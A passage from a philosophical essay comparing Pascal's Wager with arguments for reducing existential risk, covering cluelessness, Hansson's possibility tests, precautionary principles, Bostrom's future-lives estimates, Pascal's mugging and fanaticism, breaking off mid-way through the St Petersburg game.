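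Suppose ten programmes each address a different catastrophe, cost £100 million, and lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, each programme saves 800 expected lives, at £125,000 a life. A government with £100 million can fund any one of them, and having no reason to prefer one is not a reason to fund none, just as having equal credence in two gods was not a reason to worship neither.

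Munthe's point has more force if the list is endless. Humanity can only die out once, so the probabilities that each scenario will be the cause can't add up to more than 1. If a trillion scenarios were equally likely, each would have a probability of at most one in a trillion, and cutting one of those risks by 1% would save less than a ten-thousandth of a life on average. But nobody has to treat the scenarios as equally likely. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact by counting craters, and even people who disagree about the risk of nuclear war can agree that it is more likely than a demon in a statue. The estimability reply works well here, because a rough ranking is enough to decide where to spend money first.

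Maximizing expected value also does not require spending everything on one danger. The hundredth million spent on tracking asteroids will probably lead to fewer discoveries than the first, and at some point the next million will do more good elsewhere.

Some precautions would also protect people from several catastrophes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Jebari (2015), in *Existential risks*, argues that neither probabilistic risk analysis nor decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes can deal with unforeseen extinction events. He borrows an idea from safety engineering, where designers add barriers without knowing exactly what will go wrong. He proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are continuously occupied. The refuges fit his reply to Munthe, which drew on Sven Ove Hansson's work, because the case for them doesn't depend on any single scenario. They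 might shelter people from an epidemic or a nuclear winter, though not from a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

### When a precaution might backfire

A harder worry to answer is that a precaution might cause a disaster as bad as the one it is supposed to prevent. Munthe says in his lecture slides *The Price of Precaution* (2015) that the reason for precaution "cuts both ways". Humanity might need geoengineering, AI, synthetic biology or space technology to survive some extreme danger, so halting their development could itself create extreme risk. Karlsson gives more familiar examples on Debunking Denialism. Caution about nuclear power can lead countries to burn more carbon, and fear of genetically modified crops can leave people to die of vitamin A deficiency. *Democratising Risk* similarly says that the academic study of existential risk currently poses a high level of "response risk",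 the danger that comes from responses to a threat.

In the Wager, p and q were credences in two gods. Here, let p be the probability that a measure prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and q the probability that it causes one that would otherwise not have happened. If either catastrophe would destroy the same value V, then before costs the measure is worth

(p − q)V.

This comparison has the same form as the one between a god and its opposite. It doesn't include the overall probability of catastrophe.

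Suppose researchers knew that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war this century was exactly 10%, and a government was considering a missile defence system. The system might discourage an attack, or it might frighten a rival into attacking before it was ready. The first two rows of the table show possible outcomes. In the last row, nobody knows the total risk, which could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, but there is good evidence that the system would prevent 5% of whatever risk there is and add 2%.

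| Evidence about the measure | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranges don't overlap | 0.4% to 0.5% | 0.05% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.45% |
| The ranges overlap | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.05% to 0.3% | −0.2% to 0.45% |
| The ranges overlap, but p is always 2.5 times q | 0.05% to 1% | 0.02% to 0.4% | 0.03% to 0.6% |

With eight billion lives at stake, the second row ranges from 16 million expected deaths to 36 million expected lives saved. Counting future generations would multiply both figures by the same factor, and the government still wouldn't know whether to build the system. Knowing that the risk of war is exactly 10% doesn't help either. In the last row, the total risk is very uncertain, but building the system is clearly better than not building it if the cost is low enough.

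So a government can estimate a risk well without knowing what to do about it, and it can have a clear reason to act even when its estimate is poor. This is awkward for defenders of the estimability reply, who usually discuss the probability of the catastrophe and say little about whether a remedy would help. The experts who expected a crisis communications network to cut the risk of nuclear war by a quarter were at least claiming to know that it would lower the risk. Scouras doubts that anyone knows whether large cuts in weapons would lower the risk or raise it. For AI, people disagree about whether restricting development would lower or raise the risk of extinction.

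### When opposite possibilities cancel

A critic might go further and say that opposite possibilities cancel, so that a measure with an unclear effect is worth nothing. Philosophers have studied a general form of this problem, which they call cluelessness. Every act has countless unforeseeable effects, which could easily outweigh the foreseeable ones. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children could have a murderous dictator as a descendant.

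Greaves denies that such effects actually cancel out. If each of many independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will usually be some way from zero. The average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Whether it was in fact better to help the old lady therefore depends almost entirely on accidental effects.

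The *expected* values do cancel, however. For any story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping her does, and nobody has reason to find one more plausible than the other. Greaves thinks a person should give the two stories equal credence. She accepts that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions when people apply it without limits, and that nobody has worked out exactly what those limits should be. But she points out that statisticians use something like it when they analyse a medical trial from a starting assumption that favours no particular result.

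She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one act to have much better unforeseen consequences, different reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, because the children may later have children, and because parents who lose fewer children may choose to have fewer. There are serious arguments for and against the view that a larger population would do harm, and they aren't symmetrical. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require a person to be exactly 50% confident whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

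Karlsson's statue is a case of simple cluelessness. A demon is as likely to emerge if people leave the statue alone as if they blow it up, so p equals q, and the expected gain from blowing it up is zero however terrible the demon would be. Missile defence is a complex case, because the way it might prevent a war is different from the way it might start one. Nobody knows whether p equals q here, so a critic has no basis for claiming that the effects cancel.

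Religious hypotheses also include both simple and complex cases. Cargile's gods are about as simple as a case can be, since for every god who prefers to contemplate the number 7, there could be one who hates it. But Duncan's comparison between the god who saves Christians and the god who saves sceptics looks complex, since it requires weighing scripture against a moral argument.

Greaves tentatively represents a clueless person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which the evidence allows. In the second row of the missile defence table, building the system has a higher expected value on some of these functions and a lower one on others. She considers several rules for what the government may then do:

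- On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function. The government may build the system or not, as it likes.
- On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function. The government may neither build the system nor refrain from building it, which isn't much help.
- On a third rule, there is no fact about whether either option is permissible.

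None of these rules requires the government to build. The existential risk argument was supposed to show that even a small chance of preventing extinction justifies large spending. When the sign of p − q is unclear, the argument can show at most that the spending is allowed, and only under the liberal rule.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. If so, it would be a problem for critics as well as advocates, because people could no longer dismiss even the demon by giving its two versions equal credence.

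### Hansson's two tests

People can also argue about possibilities without assigning any probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, looked at debates about nanotechnology in which critics feared that self-replicating machines would replace humanity, while enthusiasts hoped to bring frozen people back to life. Nobody knew whether any of this was feasible. Hansson calls an argument that relies only on something being possible a mere possibility argument. In the negative form, one argues that A can lead to B and B should not happen, so A should not happen.

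Such arguments can be good. Suppose a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone should tell him that the pistol might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think so. But people can make mere possibility arguments against anything, since almost any act might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

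Under the test of alternative effects, the argument fails if A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. One of his examples is the fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But governments might just as plausibly use the robots to gather intelligence, and better intelligence on both sides might make war less likely.

The argument fails the test of alternative causes if something equally bad is just as plausible without A. For example, critics worried that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't, but any useful new technology could create such a divide.

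"Just as plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which result is more plausible. Hansson adds that when two possibilities are equally urgent, the counterargument removes the case against A but doesn't show that A is a good idea. The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger has no benefit comparable to the visitor's life, and it is more likely to kill him than putting the pistol down.

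Hansson wants the tests to stop people from reacting only to possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, or only to those that suit their existing views. An advocate who spent everything on the first catastrophe that came to mind would make the former mistake.

### Nuclear war, black holes, AI and the demon

The table applies the tests to four arguments.

| Argument | Alternative effect | Alternative cause |
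|---|---|---|
| Keeping nuclear missiles on alert can lead to an accidental war | Missiles on alert may deter a deliberate war | War can start in other ways, but a launch within minutes of a false alarm requires missiles on alert |
| Running a collider can create a black hole that destroys the Earth | A discovery may one day help avert a disaster | Cosmic rays cause similar collisions anyway |
| Developing more powerful AI can lead to extinction | AI may prevent extinction from another cause | Another developer may build the same system |
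| Leaving the statue alone can release a demon | Blowing it up may release the demon | Any other statue may contain one |

Nuclear war has the best evidence of the four, but the argument for taking missiles off alert is weak as long as it relies only on what might happen. Keeping missiles on alert might cause an accidental war, but it might also deter an attack, and the two effects matter equally. People who want to take missiles off alert therefore need evidence, such as the record of false alarms and how little time leaders have to check one.

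Physicists who defended colliders by pointing to cosmic rays were in effect using the test of alternative causes. A critic can answer that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth. The danger would then be specific to colliders again, so physicists also need the evidence from dense stars. The alternative effect is also rather speculative. Munthe lists a better understanding of nature among the LHC's possible benefits and adds, "who knows what that may lead to?"

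For AI, the result depends on who is supposed to stop. If one company stops and a rival builds the same system a year later, extinction is about as plausible either way, so the argument gives the company little reason to stop. It gives governments acting together a better reason, because if no one builds the system, no one can lose control of it. The test of alternative effects is harder to apply. Munthe's slides mention wealth for all as a possible benefit of AI, but wealth isn't as urgent as survival. Preventing an engineered epidemic that would otherwise kill everyone would be urgent enough. Whether AI preventing such an epidemic is as plausible as AI causing a catastrophe is a question about evidence, on which people who work on AI will disagree.

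The argument about the demon fails both tests, and so does the simplest version of the Wager. Worship could lead to salvation, but it could also lose a person the favour of a god who rewards doubt. A generous god might also save people who never worshipped.

Hansson's tests still involve a kind of estimation. Anyone who calls one effect "not less plausible" than another is comparing p with q, even without numbers, and two people who disagree about deterrence will disagree about which arguments fail. High stakes also make the tests harder to use. Only something as important as human survival can balance extinction, so people who look for an alternative effect often answer one exotic story with another. Hansson later developed a longer procedure in which scientists examine the possibilities before anyone applies the tests. This seems the right order, since some of the exotic stories will be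 scientifically impossible. Hansson also warns in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics can do harm by diverting attention from more urgent issues.

### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it is real. The Catastrophe Principle is a bad one because it demands a remedy for every possible catastrophe, including those that remedies might cause. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It starts from maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner would use maximin only when all of these conditions hold:

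- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

An example by the economist John Harsanyi shows why maximin needs such conditions. A New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, she should take the bad job because the plane might crash. Maximin doesn't apply here under Gardiner's conditions, because the risk of a crash can be estimated from accident records and she cares a great deal about the better job.

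The realism condition excludes the demon and Cargile's gods, and it presumably lets in nuclear war. But it still requires evidence, though it is less strict than a requirement for probabilities. The condition about gains is a problem for people who want to stop AI development. If they think AI could cure most diseases, they probably care a lot about what they would be giving up. Maximin also provides no way to choose when every option could realistically end in extinction, because the worst outcomes are then equally bad. If AI might kill everyone, and doing without it might leave humanity defenceless against something else, an advocate of precaution has to argue that one of these outcomes isn't realistic, which requires comparing the evidence for them.

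Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, accepts the parallel with Pascal. He argues for precaution along the lines of Pascal and the American philosopher William James, without assuming that his readers believe the uncertain models that predict a catastrophe. Munthe could hardly accuse him of applying a double standard. But anyone who argues this way still has to deal with precautions that might backfire. If a measure is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, a prudent person has no more reason to adopt it than anyone else.

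### What replaces estimability

Hansson's tests and Gardiner's conditions distinguish cases where evidence favours an action over its opposite from cases where it doesn't. This distinction replaces the claim that technological risks differ from gods because their probabilities can be estimated, rather than supporting it. By this standard, giving leaders more time to recognise a false alarm is very different from blowing up a statue. But a missile defence system that might equally well prevent or provoke a war raises much the same problem as Duncan's two gods, however precisely anyone can estimate the chance of war.

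The new distinction could also favour a religion. A reader who considers the gospels good evidence will think a god who saves Christians is more likely than one who saves sceptics, so the finite Wager may well succeed for that reader. A defender of the existential risk argument who adopts the distinction therefore can't dismiss religious wagers as a group. They have to say that the evidence for the gospels is weak, a claim that many people believe but that has nothing to do with technology.

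In return, critics can no longer refute the defender's case for a particular precaution just by inventing a demon. However, the defender has to make that case separately for each precaution. "Reducing existential risk" has a positive value by definition, but it is hard to show that a communications network or a ban on some kind of AI would reduce that risk.

### When to stop investigating

If nobody knows whether p is larger than q, the obvious response is to fund research. Munthe's *The Black Hole Challenge* is about how anyone could justify stopping. Institutions often handle gaps in knowledge with fixed rules, such as those setting the evidence a drug needs before doctors can prescribe it. The cut-off may be slightly arbitrary, but at some point deciding matters more than being more certain. When extinction is at stake, Munthe finds it hard to see how deciding could ever matter more. Each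 existential risk then pulls in all the available time and money, like a black hole.

Munthe sketches two ways out. One starts with a range of options, from using a new technology immediately, through increasing amounts of research, to never using it. If an option somewhere in the middle is good enough, doing less research would be irresponsible and doing more would be hard to justify. Munthe hasn't settled what "good enough" means, but he doubts that it can depend entirely on the options available. If people already lived to 300 and a risky treatment might extend this to 400, every option might be more than good enough, while if the choice was between living to 30, 40 or 50, none might be. A purely relative standard also wouldn't help with extinction, because the stakes are so high that it would lead back towards spending everything.

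His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when the research will end. People are reluctant to start projects with vague prospects and no clear end, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to continue. A fixed end point helps with both problems. Because its justification is practical, Munthe thinks the end point only has to be reasonable and can be somewhat arbitrary.

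A government unsure about missile defence could fund five years of research, for instance. It would build the system if the whole range for p − q moved far enough above zero to justify the cost, and abandon it if the whole range fell below. If the range still included zero, it would spend the money on something with a clearer effect, such as the communications network. But an advocate who counts 10¹⁶ future lives may refuse to stop after five years. If a sixth year had a one in a billion chance of showing that p and q differed by 0.1%, and so of preventing the wrong choice, it would be worth about

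10⁻⁹ × 0.001 × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 expected lives.

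## When the probability is known but very small

In the missile defence example, a sixth year of research was worth 10,000 expected lives because it had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a mistake that would raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Many people would find that hard to accept even if they knew the one-in-a-billion figure was exactly right. So a good estimate may not be enough to distinguish an argument from Pascal's Wager, because the problem may be letting such a tiny probability decide anything.

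The 10¹⁶ future lives in that example come from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If a normal life lasts about a century, that makes

(10⁹ years / 100 years) × 10⁹ people = 10¹⁶ lives.

He uses this number to claim that cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸, a millionth of one percentage point, is worth a hundred million lives.

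Bostrom calls 10¹⁶ his most conservative estimate. Another one includes minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe, and comes to 10⁵² lives. He writes that even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That would be 10²⁰ lives, but his own inputs give

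0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

which is ten billion times more. Intuition is no help in catching a slip like this, since both numbers are far too large to picture.

Even 10¹⁶ may be too high. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, and he begins with cumulative risk. Preventing one catastrophe secures the next billion years only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose the risk in every century is one in six, Toby Ord's estimate for this century. If humanity survived this century, it would then last about five more on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 5 × 10⁹ future lives, and Bostrom's tiny cut in the risk would save 50 of them instead of 100 million. Counting the eight billion people now alive would add another 80 lives saved.

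An advocate can answer that the danger will fall sharply once humanity learns to handle its new technologies. That may be right, but it is a forecast about ten million centuries, and a good estimate of this century's risk does little to support it.

### The president and the doomsday weapon

Häggström tried out Bostrom's way of calculating on an invented case. As Debunking Denialism tells it, the president of the United States learns that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic in Germany can trigger a doomsday weapon. The president can destroy the country with nuclear weapons, killing everyone in it, or do nothing. With about 80 million people in Germany and 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, bombing saves

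10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives

and kills 8 × 10⁷ people. Expected value favours bombing by 125 to 1. Häggström refuses to bomb. He doesn't give up expected value altogether, but he thinks there are some things nobody may do, whatever the calculation recommends.

The example stipulates the probability, so nobody can object that it is a guess. Most people still find the case troubling, so a better estimate won't remove the problem.

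Part of the trouble with the example is that it involves killing. To set that aside, suppose the president could stop the lunatic by spending money that would otherwise have saved 80 million lives. A rule against mass murder would no longer settle the question. Anyone who still thought the money should go to the 80 million would be objecting either to the role of the tiny probability or to counting people who don't exist yet. Whether future people count makes a large difference. If only the eight billion people now alive count, stopping the lunatic saves 8,000 expected lives, and expected value favours saving the 80 million by 10,000 to 1.

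*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* defends longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. It points out that the same example, the Germany case, is a classic objection to all forms of consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. That is a fair answer to the objection about killing. But a consequentialist surgeon who kills one patient to save five expects the five to live, whereas the president expects, with near certainty, to kill 80 million people for nothing.

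According to Debunking Denialism, Bostrom would find the decision to bomb trivial. But in his own paper, Bostrom recommends maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and he says there are clearly other moral ends.

### Schell's infinite stake

The American journalist Jonathan Schell made a more extreme argument in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which called for abolishing nuclear weapons. He admitted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would cause extinction, so the risk might be only a fraction. But he held that the stake was infinite in human terms, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that people must treat nuclear weapons as though their use were certain to end the species.

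Matheson, in *The sublime rhetoric of Pascal's wager*, considers Schell's argument the clearest use of the Wager's logic in debates about nuclear weapons. The argument requires no estimate of probability, so once someone has shown that extinction is possible, the evidence about false alarms, soot and harvests is irrelevant to it. Anyone who defends the existential risk argument by saying that the probability of nuclear war can be estimated is therefore defending a different argument from Schell's.

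Matheson finds the same logic in former US vice-president Dick Cheney's "One Percent Doctrine", which held that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Schell wanted governments to disarm, while Cheney's doctrine supported military action. Matheson thinks such arguments work by presenting people with something too big to reason about, so disputing the calculation won't defeat them. This may well explain why they are persuasive, but a government still has to choose between Schell's policy and Cheney's.

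Assigning infinite value to survival doesn't help us choose between policies, for the same reason that every plan was equally good in the infinite version of the Wager. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, applies this to climate change. If the United States burned as much fossil fuel as possible, it might set off runaway warming. But it might also provoke voters into electing the country's first Green government, or persuade benevolent aliens to step in. If survival has infinite value, burning the fuel has both an infinite expected benefit and an infinite expected cost, and so does cutting emissions.

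Rendall argues that the loss from extinction would be enormous but finite, so probabilities matter. Higher emissions are much more likely than lower ones to cause permanent impoverishment, which is a reason to cut emissions. Treating the loss as finite would also give Schell's readers a reason to disarm if disarmament made extinction less likely, but someone would have to show that it did, and by roughly how much.

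### Pascal's mugging

A tiny probability can dominate a decision even when the stakes are finite. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal, who always maximizes expected value, hands over the wallet.

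The mugger wins because he can choose the prize after hearing how little Pascal trusts him. If the wallet is worth w and Pascal's credence in the promise is p, any prize worth more than w/p gives the offer a higher expected value than the wallet. The trick fails if p shrinks as fast as the prize grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it might, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide what happens to a vast number of others. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version in which the chance that somebody has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. Naming a bigger number then doesn't raise the expected value of the mugger's offer.

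The page also says that the mugging does not appear to affect the case for work on AI safety or other existential risks. That conclusion seems to need more argument for anyone who accepts Hanson's penalty. An advocate who claims to influence the fate of 10¹⁶ people would start with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ that the claim is true, which makes the expected benefit about one life. Evidence could raise the probability, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty seems to require people to disbelieve even overwhelming evidence that they can affect vast numbers of others. For example, a president who watched the lunatic arm the doomsday weapon would have to keep doubting the threat because so many lives were at stake.

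Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magical prize with the future of humanity. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only vaccine that would work. So the descendant should buy the stranger a pint. He gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and, supposing that the plague is real, he gives the rest of the story one in a million. With Bostrom's ten quadrillion future lives, the pint is worth

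10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 expected lives.

The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from some other cause before the billion years are up. He puts the chance of that at 99%, which reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. The mugger takes a life to be about 20,000 days and calculates a tenth of it as 200 days. The correct figure is 2,000, so the error favours the descendant.

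The long-term future matters less to the mugging than Balfour's presentation suggests. Even if we count only the eight billion people now alive, all of whom the plague would kill, the pint saves 0.000008 expected lives for £2, or one life for £250,000. Many safety regulations cost far more than that per life saved. The suspicious step comes earlier, when the descendant chooses his credences arbitrarily. He has no more reason to say one in a million than one in a trillion. No evidence keeps the bottom of his range above the break-even point, so by the earlier standard he can keep his £2.

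The mugger then tells the descendant that everything he does carries some risk of ending humanity. If he drives to a shop near diplomatic buildings, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the rival shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger agrees that either choice could lead to disaster, but says this doesn't make the two risks exactly equal. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of one in a quadrillion between the risks outweighs any ordinary reason for choosing a shop. These two stories aren't symmetrical, unlike Greaves's stories about the old lady and the dictator, so symmetry gives no reason to think the risks cancel.

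These examples rely on invented numbers, but others need not. Suppose that astronomers with excellent records calculate that a £2 donation towards a telescope has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing an impact that would cause extinction. By Bostrom's reckoning, this donation is also worth ten lives. Some defenders of work on existential risk would accept this result. They hold that a probability based on good evidence is not Pascalian, however small it is, and they defend this view by analogy with voting.

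In a close election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is very roughly 1/N. If the better party would make each of the N citizens £100 better off, a vote has an expected value of

(1/N) × N × £100 = £100.

Because the number of voters cancels out, a vote is worth the same in a country with ten million voters as in one with a billion. Yet under a rule that ignored every chance below one in a hundred million, people should vote in the first country and stay at home in the second. This is a good argument against dismissing a probability just because it is small. But in the election, the number of citizens is as well established as the chance of casting the deciding vote, because officials can count them. The telescope's value also depends on whether people will still be around in a billion years, and astronomers' records provide no evidence about that.

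### Whether the probabilities are small

A different reply from advocates is that the danger they want to prevent isn't improbable. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2009 in "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, people dismiss a gamble with a large payoff as a Pascal's Wager, although the Wager's flaw isn't the size of its payoff. A large payoff doesn't show that the probability is small or that other possibilities will cancel the payoff.

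One reader commented that discussions of Pascal's mugging had made this argument outdated. He thought the size of the payoffs was what was wrong with the Wager. Christianity's existence, he argued, is a little evidence for it, so rival gods don't quite cancel out, and huge payoffs magnify the remaining difference. Another reader replied that he was confusing the Wager with the mugging. The first reader seems right about finite prizes, since a small difference between p and s was enough to decide the finite Wager. But his point doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main claim that nobody can tell how likely an outcome is from how much it matters.

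Bostrom says that people who have examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he adds that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* cites Ord's one in six and suggests that good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce the risk by 1–10%. If that means a fraction of the existing risk, the more modest end of this range gives

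p × r = 1/6 × 0.01 = 1/600.

This reduction in risk is more than 100,000 times as large as the tiny one Bostrom considers. It would save about 13 million expected lives among people now alive, so the advocate could argue for it without appealing to lives over the next billion years.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* agrees that the real danger lies in reasoning from probabilities like one in a sextillion, and attributes part of it to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a hundred projects would each save ten lives, but the estimates are sometimes ten times too high and sometimes ten times too low. A donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will expect to save 100 lives but will save ten. The rougher the estimates, the larger the shortfall the donor should expect. This is a reason to mark down a speculative project with a spectacular estimate, regardless of how small its probability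 is.

A reader who works in AI safety offered a better version of the sceptic's complaint in the comments on that post. The risk of extinction may not be tiny, but the amount by which a typical person can change it is. A survey that puts the risk at 10% doesn't answer this. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* replies that it can't follow that nobody should do the work. Suppose 10,000 people, working together, would reduce a risk of 10% to 9%. On average, each of them accounts for one ten-thousandth of that percentage point:

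0.01 / 10,000 = one in a million.

Gregory Lewis compares chances of this size with the risks that safety engineers guard against. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and airlines build their procedures around it, yet nobody calls this a case of Pascal's mugging. Rendall gives an example from home insurance, in which a homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk of a fire is 1 in 10,000, as an adviser says, and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is 0.00046, so cover that would be worth $500,000 after a fire has an expected value of $230 and is a sensible purchase at $200.

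The table puts the examples side by side. It leaves out the 80 million deaths that bombing Germany would cause.

| Choice | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives, if only people now alive count | Expected lives, with 10¹⁶ at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 1% of a one-in-six risk | 1 in 600 | 13 million | 17 trillion |
| Being one of the 10,000 workers | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
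| Bombing Germany | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| Bostrom's tiny cut | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
| Buying Balfour's pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | 10 |

The worker and the president have the same chance of saving the world, but the worker's is small only because 10,000 people share the job. If they all turn up, they have a 1% chance of preventing extinction. The president's chance is small because there is probably no doomsday weapon. Buying a pint is unlikely to save the world for a similar reason. Even if everybody in the pub bought one, their chance of stopping the plague couldn't be more than one in a billion, because that is the credence that there is a plague.

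So a sceptic who calls the worker's contribution Pascalian has to say the same about voting and most of what pilots do. This reply is strong if 10,000 people really would reduce the risk by a percentage point. Lewis's airlines can count engine failures and see whether their precautions reduce them. For AI, both the 10% and the reduction are expert guesses of the kind the tournament collected, and somebody who thinks they are inflated a thousandfold will not be persuaded by a comparison with aviation. Like the claim that the probabilities can be estimated, the claim that they are large needs evidence, for r as well as p.

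### Fanaticism or ignoring small chances

The arguments so far don't settle what people should do when they know a probability is tiny. Fanaticism is the view that, however small the probability, a chance of a large enough good is better than a given sure good. This sounds absurd, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found that the alternatives are also hard to accept.

Their argument uses a series of swaps. Suppose an official can save a million people for certain. Somebody offers her a 99% chance of saving ten million instead, which looks like a good swap. She can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99.

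| Swaps | Chance of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10⁷ |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10¹⁰⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁶ |
| 2,000 | 1 in 540 million | 10²⁰⁰⁶ |

After 2,000 swaps she will almost certainly save nobody. Suppose every swap was an improvement, and that betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then she has done the right thing, and fanaticism is true. She can avoid this conclusion by refusing a swap somewhere, but then she gives up the chance to save ten times as many lives for a very slightly higher probability of success. Or she can reject transitivity and say that each swap is an improvement although the last gamble is worse than the first. She faces this dilemma even though every probability in the series is known exactly.

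Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism by showing what people have to believe if they reject it. One way to reject it is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra happy lives count for less as the total rises. The value of a million more lives would then depend on how many happy lives there have already been. A government choosing between a certain rescue and a risky one might have to ask archaeologists how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing it does can affect them. Wilkinson also argues that a person who rejects fanaticism may turn down a gamble even though she knows she would want to accept it after doing some historical research, whatever she learned.

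Bradley Monton takes the other side. He thinks people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because a person who keeps maximizing expected value can end up destitute and have gained nothing. In his version of the mugging, a stranger hands somebody a baby and asks them to torture it, claiming that this will spare a huge number of creatures in a distant galaxy from suffering. If the number is large enough, torture can have the higher expected value. Like Häggström's president, the person may refuse on moral grounds, but Monton's rule also gives people a reason to refuse a mugger who only asks for their wallet.

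It is hard to decide where to set the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which such men didn't worry about. With that cut-off, pilots could stop practising for engine failures. Monton leaves the choice to the individual, but with any cut-off, whether a risk can be ignored may depend on whether it is counted singly or together with similar risks. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. A pedestrian with a cut-off of one in 100,000 could ignore this risk at every crossing, but after 50 years of crossing one road a day this way, the chance of having been injured would be about 14%.

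Every particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, so a person who ignored outcomes that improbable would have to ignore every possible result. Somebody who wants to discount small probabilities must first decide which outcomes to group together, and should have a better reason for the grouping than convenience, because it determines which outcomes are ignored.

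More recent work also casts doubt on fanaticism. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* cites Wilkinson for the claim that abandoning expected value leads to contradictions and Kosonen (2025) for the claim that following it does too. Jeffrey Sanford Russell argues that the general principles behind two of the recent arguments for fanaticism, including the one about historical research, are inconsistent with fanaticism.

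A well-known gamble, the St Petersburg game, shows how this can happen. A machine tosses a coin until it lands tails. It saves two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

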